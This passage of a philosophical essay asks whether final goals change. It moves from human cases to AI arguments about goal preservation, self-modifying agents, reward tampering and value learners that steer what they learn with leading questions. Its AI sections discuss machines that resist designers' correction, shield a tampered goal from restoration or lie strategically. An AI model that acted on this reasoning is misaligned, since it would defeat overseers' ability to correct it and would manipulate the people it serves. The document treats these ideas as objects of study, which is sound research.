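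Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom to set weights such as w, but the woman has to set them now, before she has changed. If she sets them according to what she cares about today, the decision still ultimately rests on her present values. In any case, the calculation would only help her decide whether to have an experience that would probably make her love a child.

### Was it the same goal all along?

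Stigler and Becker explained a listener's growing love of music by a utility function that never changed, and someone could treat all these people in the same way. Kate always wanted a worthwhile life, and found it in surgery. The student always wanted to be cultured. In general form, the argument is:

1. A person used to pursue A and now pursues B.
2. She may have a deeper goal, G, and have once believed that A was the best way to achieve G and now believe that B is.
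3. In that case her final goal has not changed, only her beliefs about means.
4. For any A and B, someone can find a G that fits.
5. So final goals never really change.

The fourth step is true because G can be anything, even "doing whatever seems most worthwhile at the time". But the conclusion doesn't follow. A description can fit everything a person has done and still be false, like most of the combinations of values and planners that fit the man who praised the novel. The argument also establishes a G only for each change separately. Showing that a person's final goals never change would require a single G that explains all her changes.

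Losing religious faith is a good test case, because it involves a change of belief as well as an apparent change of goal. Suppose a woman enters a convent at twenty to serve God. At forty-five, she stops believing that God exists, leaves, and goes to work in a hostel for homeless people.

She may have wanted to do good all her life. She thought obeying God was the best way to do it, and when she lost that belief she found another way. Her change would then be like that of the brother who stops wanting to give his sister penicillin when he learns it would kill her.

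Or the nun may have wanted to serve God for God's sake. Hume's theory can explain how she lost this goal, since it depended on a God she no longer believed in, but it doesn't explain why she then wanted to work in a hostel. In an online discussion about whether human goals are fixed, one participant argued that people who lose their faith need something new to do because their old goals no longer fit what they believe about the world. On this account, the nun acquired a new final goal after losing the old one.

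It is also possible that she still wants to serve God as much as ever but thinks there is nobody to serve. The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| What happened to her goal | At thirty, if she had to choose between serving God and doing good | At fifty, if she became certain again that God exists |
|---|---|---|
| She always wanted to do good | She does good | She returns only if she can do more good there |
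| She wanted to serve God and later acquired a new goal | She serves God | She is torn, or stays at the hostel |
| She still wants to serve God but thinks there is no God | She serves God | She returns to the convent |

Neither test is easy to carry out. Most believers think that serving God is doing good, so at thirty she might deny that she had to choose. She may also have had two final goals from the beginning, and losing one left her more time for the other. But the possibilities differ, and her life could provide evidence for or against each. If she had spent ten happy years in a silent order and never asked whether her prayers helped anyone, it would be hard to believe that she served God only as a means of doing good.

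### Naming the deeper goal in advance

Timing makes a great difference to how much the deeper goal explains. Suppose that before the nun's crisis, her sister thinks there is a 50% chance that her deepest goal is to do good. If it is, the sister expects her to take a job like the one at the hostel with a probability of 80%, and if it isn't, with a probability of 20%. When the nun takes the job, the probability that the sister was right rises:

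0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the nun had opened a wine bar instead, it would have fallen to 20%. Suppose that a friend names the deeper goal only after seeing what she does. If she works in the hostel, the friend says that she always wanted to do good. If she joins a choir, the friend says that she always wanted to belong, and if she opens the bar, that she always wanted to be happy. Since the friend would have found a deeper goal whatever she did, her work in the hostel is no evidence that she had one.

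Some online exchanges about fixed goals show the same difference. One participant proposed that keeping the body within healthy limits was a better example of a fixed human goal than people's values. Another pointed out that people starve themselves to death for causes and choose martyrdom. The first then admitted that it was too strong to say this goal could never be overridden, but said it was still much harder to disturb than most others. The proposal was useful because it named the goal in advance, so hunger strikes could count as evidence against it.

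In another exchange, a participant observed that people once had a mixture of wants that included both sex and children. Contraception separated the two, and many people now say that sex was the part they really valued. A survey taken before contraception would probably have had mixed results. The participant suspected that people afterwards call the wants they kept their "true values". This suspicion fits psychologists' findings on memory and the true self.

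Sometimes, though, a person has only redescribed a value they already had. One writer considered a parent who says they love their child unconditionally, then hears of an imaginary machine that would replace the child's mind with Napoleon's and realises they wouldn't love the result. The writer took this as an example of a value changing as someone's picture of the world grows. A reader replied that the parent had only begun to describe the same love more accurately. The reader seems to have the better case, because the parent would presumably have reacted the same way if they had heard of the machine a year earlier.

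Suppose a man watches a film about slaughterhouses at twenty, believes everything in it, and eats a hamburger afterwards. At fifty, after thirty years of eating meat, he watches the same film and can't bring himself to eat meat again, out of concern for animals. His different response to the same information and the same choice is evidence against the view that his final goal stayed the same.

Someone who thinks the man's final goal never changed can reasonably look for a belief that did, perhaps about whether pigs have feelings. If no such belief turns up, they may say that he always had a more complicated goal, which was to eat meat until about fifty and then to protect animals. A goal like that never changes, because it is only a list of what he wants at each age.

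Even a goal like "to do what is right", which might seem basic enough to survive the nun's loss of faith and the man's change of diet, can disappear. One participant in the discussion of fixed goals recalled feeling strongly, when young, that there was a single true ethics and that it was important to find and follow it. Over the years that feeling faded, and particular cases of harm came to matter more. Looking back, the participant found this younger self strange but could not fully show that it had been wrong. Someone could always propose a still deeper goal behind both attitudes, but they would need independent evidence for it.

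### What each side must concede

People who think final goals never change have to accept that being able to redescribe a change in terms of a deeper goal is not evidence that the final goal stayed the same. They can make their claim testable by naming the deeper goal beforehand and saying what would count against it. They can also protect the claim from counterexamples by choosing a goal as broad as living well. But the nun could have pursued that goal equally well in the convent, the hostel or the wine bar. If it is her only final goal, then nearly everything other people would call her values changed.

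Those who think people can reason their way to new final goals must concede that the reasoning starts from ends or desires they already have. Richardson's deliberator has other ends to fit the new one to, and Callard's student already wants to love music. None of these philosophers shows how someone like Owen Wingrave, with no motive that leads towards the army, could reason himself into it. Much of the change also comes from habit, pleasure and practice, which are not reasoning in any strict sense.

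Hume's followers can accept that final goals change and still keep his main point, which was about what reason can do alone. They can agree that Michelle acquired a final goal she lacked when she first pruned the tree, and that thinking about her enjoyment helped her acquire it. They would deny that thinking could have done this without the enjoyment, but Millgram doesn't claim that it could.

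## Does rationality require an agent to keep its final goals?

Michelle did nothing to stop herself from coming to love trees, and Callard's student works hard to change what she loves. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a highly rational agent would instead resist any change to its final goals. If they are right, people who let their final goals change are less than fully rational, and a powerful machine with the wrong goal would try to stop anyone from correcting it.

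### From having a goal to guarding it

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he started from microeconomics rather than speculation about machine psychology, and asked what any system would do if it pursued a goal efficiently. He concluded that such systems would have "drives", including one to preserve their goals. By a drive he meant a tendency that a system will have unless someone deliberately counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most have good reason to.

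Bostrom's own version is only two sentences long, but it depends on several steps:

1. An agent has a final goal that depends partly on what happens in the future.
2. The agent's own future actions will help to determine whether it achieves that goal.
3. In the future, the agent will pursue whatever final goals it has then.
4. So it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later.
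5. It decides what to do now by asking what serves its present goal.
6. So it has a reason now to prevent changes to that goal.

The argument covers only final goals, because an agent should be quick to drop an instrumental goal that doesn't work.

People most easily overlook the step in which the agent judges a new goal by its present goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, illustrates it with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. When the machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it still has its old goal, so it chooses whichever goal would lead to more paperclips. Switching would lead to fewer, so it doesn't switch, however well it understands the case for ecosystems.

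Yudkowsky's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. He would be content with his new wishes after taking the pill, but this doesn't affect his decision.

This example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because Gandhi thinks killing is wrong and so has a reason to refuse the pill, whatever is true of goals in general. Ben, the hockey fan, is a better test. Suppose someone offers him a pill that would make him indifferent to hockey. He only watches the games, so his team will win just as often if he stops caring. He may refuse the pill because he enjoys being a fan, but the goal-preservation argument gives him no reason to, because it applies only to goals whose achievement depends on the agent's own later efforts.

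Agents with several final goals raise another difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if staying in existence helps an agent achieve one goal, it may not serve its goals as a whole. The same applies to keeping a goal. If Kate, the surgeon, also wants to be close to her daughter, she may get more of what she wants overall by caring a little less about surgery.

### A man who doesn't trust his later self

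Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, described a human parallel in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman in the 19th century will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man asking for her consent as someone else.

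Like Gandhi, he judges his future by what he wants now. But he arranges for the peasants to get the land whatever he later wants, rather than trying to keep his ideals by, say, avoiding rich friends or moving to a village. Keeping a goal is therefore only one way to make sure it is achieved, and an agent that can bind its later self has less need to keep it. He also calls his ideals essential to him, which is a separate reason for wanting to keep them and would remain even if the document could never fail.

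His precautions also carry a risk. He might change his mind at forty because he has grown greedy, or because he has learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. In the second case he would still have the same final goal, the peasants' welfare, and his younger self would want him to revoke the document. But his wife has promised to refuse either way. If an agent can't tell whether its goals or only its beliefs will change, trying to protect a goal may prevent it from correcting a mistake about how to achieve that goal.

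### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom lists four situations in which a rational agent might change its final goals on purpose. If other agents can see its goals, it could gain their trust by adopting a final goal of keeping its word. If they prefer it to have certain goals, it may change its goals to please or frustrate them. It may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. And if part of its utility function takes a lot of storage and will almost certainly never affect a decision, it may delete that part to save resources.

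He also gives the example of someone who decides to have a child. They may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. They may already want to become someone who loves a child that way, or they may want the life of a parent and accept that their goals will change. Like Gandhi, these people judge the change by their present goals, but their goals favour it.

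### Three ways to score the future

The goal-preservation argument assumes that an agent foresees how changing its goal would affect its actions, and that it judges the result by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines agents that do only one of these things, or neither. In its model, an agent takes an action at each step and also chooses its utility function for the next step, either keeping the current one or replacing it with any other. This is a form of self-modification, which means an agent changing its own decision rule or goals.

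Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function. Suppose the program will play ten games. Its present function gives it 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and it has a 60% chance of winning each game it tries to win. The bug would let it install a function that gives it 1 whatever happens. It would then have no reason to prefer one move to another, and we can suppose it would lose every game. Everitt and colleagues give later utility somewhat less weight, but leaving this out doesn't change the program's choice here.

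A "hedonistic" agent scores each future event by the utility function it will have at the time. The name is a little confusing, because such an agent need not care about pleasure. It wants its future self to give events a high score:

Keep the function: 10 × 0.6 = 6

Switch: 10 × 1 = 10

A hedonistic agent therefore switches its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to one that always gives the maximum value is an optimal choice for any such agent.

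An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present function but ignores how self-modification would change its behaviour. It predicts that it will go on playing to win:

Keep: 10 × 0.6 = 6

Switch: 10 × 0.6 = 6

The options are tied, so it may install the new function by accident and then lose all ten games.

A "realistic" agent also scores the future by its present function, but it foresees that it would stop playing to win:

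Keep: 10 × 0.6 = 6

Switch: 10 × 0 = 0

The realistic agent keeps its utility function, and it is the only one of the three agents that is safe from harmful self-modification. Everitt and colleagues worry most about the hedonistic agent. Once it has given itself a goal that is easy to satisfy, it may care only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring its old goal, although they note that it might instead not care whether people shut it down.

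### What the theorem covers

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents is about what they do, and it doesn't imply that they never change themselves. Suppose that a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy by its original utility function, u₁. It may later adopt other policies. The theorem states that at every later time t:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here h is everything that has happened so far, π₁ is the original policy, and πₜ is the agent's policy at time t. Q₁ is the expected total utility after an action, measured by u₁. So however the agent has modified itself, each action it takes is as good by its original goal as the one its original policy would have chosen.

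The proof works one step at a time. If a policy would do worse by u₁ in some situation that might arise, the agent would foresee the loss and score that policy lower. Since the agent always picks an option with the highest score, it would not adopt that policy. The same reasoning then applies to the next step.

The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The chess program could even install a function that gives 0.5 for a win instead of 1, because it would still choose the same moves. Bill Hibbard showed earlier that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. This is true even for the ignorant chess program, because keeping its function is tied for best. The newer theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

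The theorem has several limits:

- It covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. The agent might act badly in a situation that it would never bring about.
- It assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect it, and that nobody else can change it.
- It doesn't cover ordinary learning. A program that plays differently as it gains experience can still be following a single policy.
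- It doesn't stop an agent from tampering with what it observes. The chess program might rig the chessboard software to report wins.

The theorem also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on how it has modified itself. This excludes most of Bostrom's exceptions, so the theorem doesn't contradict them. If a trading partner can see the agent's goals and will deal with it only if it values honesty, the agent's observations depend on its goals. If the agent wants to become compassionate, its utility depends on its goals too.

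Even within these limits, "safe" means only that the agent goes on serving its original goal. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they designed its utility function to change as it learns what people want, it may modify itself so that it no longer learns. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their result is nearly tautological. Realistic agents do well by their original goals because the paper defines a realistic agent as one that scores everything by those goals.

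### The timing problem

The goal-preservation argument seems to imply that a rational agent makes a mistake if it drops a final goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny this. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Defenders of the goal-preservation argument can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want the argument to hold for agents with almost any final goal, including pointless ones.

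In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second because she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has on either day. Southan and colleagues call this the timing problem, because there seems to be no time at which she is irrational.

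A critic replied online that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps her goal, so by not pressing the button she fails to take a necessary means to something she wants. Similarly, a woman who intends to fly abroad tomorrow is already irrational when she burns her passport tonight, before she misses the plane.

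Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to give up the means it will later need to achieve its goal, but they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself. Marian fails to paint the wall only after she has stopped wanting to, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

This answer seems to confuse failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. People can take every sensible step and still fail through bad luck, without being irrational. If Marian makes a mistake, it is ignoring the button, which she does while she still has her goal.

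Their answer works better for some goals than for others. A thirsty man wants a glass of water in an hour only because he expects to be thirsty then. If he didn't need the water for his health, a pill that ended his thirst would suit him just as well. Similarly, if Marian wants a blue wall only while she still wants one, she loses nothing by letting the goal lapse. But the Russian nobleman wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he still cares about them at forty. Judged by his present goal, a future in which he keeps the estates is a failure even if he doesn't regret keeping them.

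Southan and colleagues could find more support in an older debate about what means-rationality requires. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* describes means-rationality as a requirement either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that someone who violates this requirement can comply in three ways. A man who intends to run a marathon but won't train can start training, give up the marathon or stop believing that he needs to train. Critics object that these are not equally rational, since talking himself out of the belief seems worse than the other two. But giving up the marathon satisfies the requirement, so dropping a goal isn't irrational in itself.

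Marian, however, still has her goal when she ignores the button. Until nightfall, she wants a blue wall and believes that pressing the button is necessary, but doesn't intend to press it. That combination violates the requirement even as Way describes it. She would have complied if she had given up the goal immediately, but it is hard to see what reason she could have had to do so while a blue wall was all she wanted.

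### Is keeping a goal worth the trouble?

In an online comment, *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He denies only that dropping the goal is irrational. Even if he is wrong, it doesn't follow that a rational agent will make any effort to protect its goals.

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

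The same can be true of a goal's protection. Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps the goal and a 10% chance if it loses it. There is a 10% risk that it will lose the goal. It could remove this risk by building defences, but they would use up so many resources that its chance of success would fall to 50%:

No defences: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

Defences: 0.5

The machine does better by accepting the risk, even though it foresees everything and judges by its present goal. If the defences used fewer resources and left it with a 58% chance, it should build them.

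In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic worry about the idea that keeping a goal "promotes" it. He argues that Bostrom's kind of argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and that two leading accounts don't support it. The calculation above takes promoting a goal to mean making it more probable, which is one of the accounts he criticises.

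### A bias towards keeping desires

Some versions of the argument reach a much stronger conclusion than Bostrom's. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes one in which an agent that is fixated on maximising its utility function, and clever enough to predict that an action would alter the function, would never take that action.

Gallow gives a counterexample to the claim that rationality requires an agent to keep its final goals. Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, has two buttons in front of her and wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. She can never press the left button if she insists on keeping her present goal, but she can press it five times in ten rounds if she lets her goal change back and forth.

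Since keeping one's desires isn't always best, Gallow asks how likely it is to be best when we know nothing about what Sia wants. He treats her desires as if they were drawn at random, so that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy her. Suppose that she can either keep her desires and then choose between a mango and a pear, or change them so that she will choose the pear. If she cares only about the fruit, she is equally likely to prefer either one. She should keep her desires if she prefers the mango, and she has no reason to change them if she prefers the pear, since she will get it either way.

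She might also care about what her desires are. There are then three possible outcomes:

- She keeps her desires and takes the mango.
- She keeps her desires and takes the pear.
- She changes her desires and takes the pear.

If we know nothing about her and consider all three outcomes equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she keeps her desires is 2/3, because two of the three outcomes require her to keep them. She can still take either fruit if she keeps her desires, while changing them settles which one she will take. Gallow expects the same mechanism to favour keeping desires in many other decisions.

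But the size of the bias depends on the options. If Sia could change her desires in three different ways, each leading to a different outcome, there would be five outcomes, and she would keep her desires in only two. She would still be more likely to keep them than to make any particular change, but only with probability 2/5.

The result also depends on how Sia makes plans. In the fruit example, she expects her later self to act on her later desires. Gallow also describes resolute agents, which choose a plan and stick to it even if they later prefer another, and agents that can bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Either kind of agent could let her desires change and still take the mango, so she would have less reason to keep her current desires.

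One reader objected that Gallow's method underestimates how often agents would seek technology and resources, because a step like improving technology could come first in almost all of the best plans even if no single plan is more likely than another. This objection matters less for his result about desires, where he does compare first steps. A bigger problem is his assumption that desires are random. He makes it for the sake of argument, and grants that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. His result therefore shows that instrumental reasoning creates some pressure to keep desires, but not how strong that pressure would be on a machine that someone had actually built.

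### Which agents would keep their goals

A narrower claim survives these objections. A rational agent would keep a final goal, or at least act as though it had, if:

- it wants the outcome whether or not it will still want it later;
- it scores possible futures by its present goals;
- it foresees how a change of goal would alter what it does;
- its later actions matter to the outcome, and it has no better way to secure it;
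- guarding the goal costs less than it gains, and it has nothing else to gain by changing it.

This is hard to deny, mainly because the conditions nearly guarantee the conclusion. Applying it to an actual agent requires showing that the agent meets those conditions, and showing that it is rational isn't enough. The hedonistic chess program maximises expected utility by its own rule just as consistently as the realistic one does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't favour either program, since they concern how an agent's preferences relate to one another, not whether it should evaluate next year by the goals it will have then.

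Someone could reply that the hedonistic program's final goal was always a high score, not winning, and that it will protect that goal. This may be a fair description of the program, but always reasoning this way means counting whatever an agent turns out to protect as its final goal. The claim that agents protect their final goals would then be true by definition.

Many agents clearly don't meet the conditions. AlphaZero considers only positions on the board, so it can't foresee a change in its own aim. People can, but they seem to underestimate how much they will change, and someone who expects to put honesty first all his life has no reason to guard against ceasing to do so. People also want many things only on the condition that they will still want them later, as a thirsty man wants water only if he will still be thirsty when he gets it.

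An engineer could read a chess program's code to find out which utility function it uses to score the future. Nobody can yet reliably do the same with a person's brain or a large language model. To find out whether people or language models guard their goals, we have to offer them a change to those goals, like Gandhi's pill, and see whether they refuse it.

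## When would a rational agent change its goals?

Gandhi refuses the pill because he would kill people after taking it. Suppose a kidnapper will kill a hundred hostages unless Gandhi takes it, and Gandhi's friends can lock him up before he harms anyone. Taking the pill would then save lives, so he should take it if he judges the choice only by how many people will die. An agent that judges everything by its present goal will usually keep that goal, but it will give the goal up when doing so is the best way to achieve it.

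### Giving up a goal in order to achieve it

Häggström puts his paperclip machine in a similar position in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A stronger machine captures it and orders it to make preserving ecosystems its goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. It can't just pretend to, because the captor can read its code. The machine has therefore changed its final goal for the sake of the old one.

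*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that probably cover most cases of this kind: the agent expects that changing its utility function will lead to a better outcome by the standards of the old one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. A machine much more powerful than everyone else wouldn't meet the second condition, so it would have no reason of this kind to change.

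One of their examples is a promise. To put numbers on it, suppose Alice owns a wire factory and can lend it to the paperclip machine for a week. In return, the machine promises to use some of the wire to mend her fences. The table gives the paperclips in tonnes. The last column is the machine's score if it changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts the same as losing 5 tonnes of paperclips.

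| What happens | Paperclips (the machine's original score) | Alice's gain | The machine's score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lends the factory and the machine mends her fences | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Alice lends the factory and the machine breaks its promise | 10 | −1 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Alice refuses | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With its original goal, the machine would break its promise to mend the fences as soon as it had the wire, because 10 tonnes is more than 7. Alice can foresee this, so she refuses to lend it the factory, and it makes only 4 tonnes. If the machine first changes its utility function and lets her see the change, she can expect it to keep its promise. She then lends it the factory, and it makes 7 tonnes.

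The machine now has a second final goal, to keep its word. At the end of the week it could make another 3 tonnes by cheating Alice, but it doesn't want to. With a contract that a court would enforce, it could have made the same 7 tonnes without changing its goal. It might also have relied on its reputation, but Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that can rewrite itself has less reputation to lose by cheating, because it could win back everyone's trust afterwards by installing a dislike of cheating.

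A complete inability to lie could be costly, though. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves a castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and only raids the fields if he is unsure. A machine that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so if it says nothing, the attacker will know the castle is weak. If losing the castle costs 10 and a raid costs 2, the average losses are:

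Unable to lie: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Able to lie, and known to be: 2

The best new goal depends on whom the agent expects to meet. In one example, a paperclip machine that expects to meet enemies gives itself a strong and visible hatred of green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

Häggström's captive might have avoided its choice by giving itself a strong dislike of yielding to threats, and making this public, before anyone captured it. Nobody gains by threatening an agent that will certainly refuse. But it is hard to define a threat precisely enough to distinguish it from ordinary bargaining. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will both get nothing. Refusing to take less than $80 looks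 like blackmail, but a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand.

Whether the captive should obey also depends on which theory of rational choice is correct. Häggström notes that it should obey under both classical theories, one of which judges an act by what it causes and the other by what it is evidence for. Functional decision theory, which is newer and disputed, apparently implies that it shouldn't. On this theory, an agent considers roughly what would happen if its whole way of deciding gave one answer or the other, and an agent that always refused such demands would receive fewer of them.

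A series of changes can defeat the goal that justified the first one. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip machine that allies itself with a thumbtack machine. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that gives half weight to each product. They then meet a third machine, which likes thumbtacks but detests paperclips, and which threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that war would leave 4 units of each product, and that giving in would leave 12 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared goal, the options come to:

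War: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4

Giving in: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6

They give in, and the former paperclip machine now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Each change was the right choice under the goal it had at the time, but the result is close to the worst possible for its first goal. The machine could have guarded against this by adding a condition to the first change that ruled out later changes that would be worse for paperclips. Its ally might then have trusted it less, because a machine with such a condition still partly serves its old goal. So an agent that changes its goal to win trust may have to put the old goal at risk.

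### When the concepts in a goal stop fitting the world

In all these cases, the agent can still state its old goal and measure how well it is meeting it. An agent that learns more about the world may lose that ability. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The machine learned classical physics first, so its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states of the world satisfy the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is its account of what the world contains.

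The machine needs a way to translate its goal. De Blanc's method matches each state in the new model with the state or states in the old model that it most resembles. Two states resemble each other if the machine would see the same things in both and the same actions would have similar results. The new state then gets the utility of the old state that matches it, or an average if several do.

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The first two columns below show the results of a computer search for the best match, with the squares numbered from the left. The third column shows the resulting utilities for de Blanc's agent, and the last shows those for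 a different agent that wanted to stand on the old square 3.

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first agent goes to the right end, as almost anyone would expect. It has reinterpreted its goal without changing it, since it would presumably have wanted the same thing if someone had told it about the fifth square at the start.

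The second agent's case is less clear. In the old corridor, square 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left. In the new corridor, square 4 is one step from the right end and square 3 is two steps from the left. De Blanc's method sends the agent to square 4, but the original goal didn't make the distance from the right end more important than the distance from the left. The agent had never chosen between the two, so the translation had no choice to preserve or overturn. The agent now has to decide, much as Nozick thought people decide how much weight their reasons have.

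Sometimes there is nothing to translate the goal into. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven, then works out that there is no heaven. Every outcome is then equally worthless by its old goal. If it had no other goal, it would have no basis for choosing a new one.

Designers could avoid such crises by defining the goal in terms of the signals the agent receives, such as a reward, because the range of possible signals stays the same whatever the agent learns about physics. De Blanc rejects this because a reward is only a stand-in for changes in the world that the designers care about, and the agent might tamper with the reward.

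The problem extends well beyond physics. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) discusses the philosopher Steve Petersen's question of whether the objects a machine makes are still paperclips once it has used up all the paper in the universe and everyone who might have clipped it together. A machine that decided they were not would have a reason to stop much earlier. An exact technical definition is of limited help, because technical terms also depend on theories that may turn out to be false. For example, chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Someone who found an old order to stop phlogiston escaping from a grain store could conclude that there was nothing to do, since phlogiston does not exist, or could guard the store against fire.

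Totschnig thinks nobody can predict how a very intelligent machine would interpret its instructions. He says that, for practical purposes, a machine that reinterprets its goal is deciding for itself what the goal will be. That seems true of the agent that wanted the third square, but not of the one that wanted the right end. The guard who prevents fires isn't inventing a purpose for the order either, since the people who wrote it were obviously worried about losing their grain.

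### Agents that learn what to want

If designers expect to make mistakes about a goal, they could build an agent that is unsure what its goal is. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposes giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of one. The agent assigns each function a probability, which depends on everything it has observed and done, and scores a possible future h like this:

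Value of h = P(U₁ given h) × U₁(h) + P(U₂ given h) × U₂(h) + …

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich either to someone's home or to their workplace. Suppose that the drone considers both equally likely to be the right place. It scores 1 for the right place and 0 for the wrong one, and it can phone the customer first at a cost of 0.1:

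Fly straight to the home: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Phone first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The drone phones the customer because it evaluates the delivery using the probabilities it will have after the call. If it used its present probabilities, delivering to either place would be worth 0.5 whatever the customer said, so the call would seem to waste 0.1.

Before the call, the drone's working goal gives equal weight to both places. Afterwards, it might want to reach the workplace and be indifferent to the home. But the pool of functions and the rule for updating the probabilities haven't changed, and they determine what its working goal would be after any experience. This makes the distinction between deep and surface values exact. The working goal is the surface value, which explains what the drone does today and is what it would report if it could talk. The deep value is the learning rule that produces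 the working goal.

The formula also assigns a number to every possible future, so the learning rule and the pool together amount to one utility function, which never changes. By that measure the drone's final goal is fixed, though its working goal can change. The designers wrote the rule down in advance, so an observer could use it to predict what the drone will want after the call, whereas anyone can invent an unchanging goal to fit what an agent has already done.

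Like the hedonistic chess program, an agent of this kind could try to make itself want something easy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when this happens in some agents that learn their values. Suppose that the drone's rule is that the right place is wherever the customer says, and that guards at the workplace turn it away half the time. If it asks a neutral question, the customer is equally likely to choose either place. If it asks "Home, as usual?", there is a 90% chance that the customer will say yes:

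Neutral question: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Leading question: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

So the drone asks the leading question. A better rule would treat a "yes" to a leading question as weak evidence, which would remove much of the advantage of asking it. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. Even under a rule that never changes, an agent may not learn honestly if it can gain by influencing what it learns.

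### Would a wiser agent question its goal?

Dewey's agent revises its working goal because its designers built it to. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent agent would question its goal even if nobody had planned for this. Totschnig takes his idea of autonomy from Kant, for whom being autonomous means giving oneself the law. A self-driving car is autonomous only in a weaker sense, since it chooses its route but not its purpose.

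Totschnig mainly argues that an agent with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid by values it recognized. He considers four theories of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution, or the agent's own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever theory is true.

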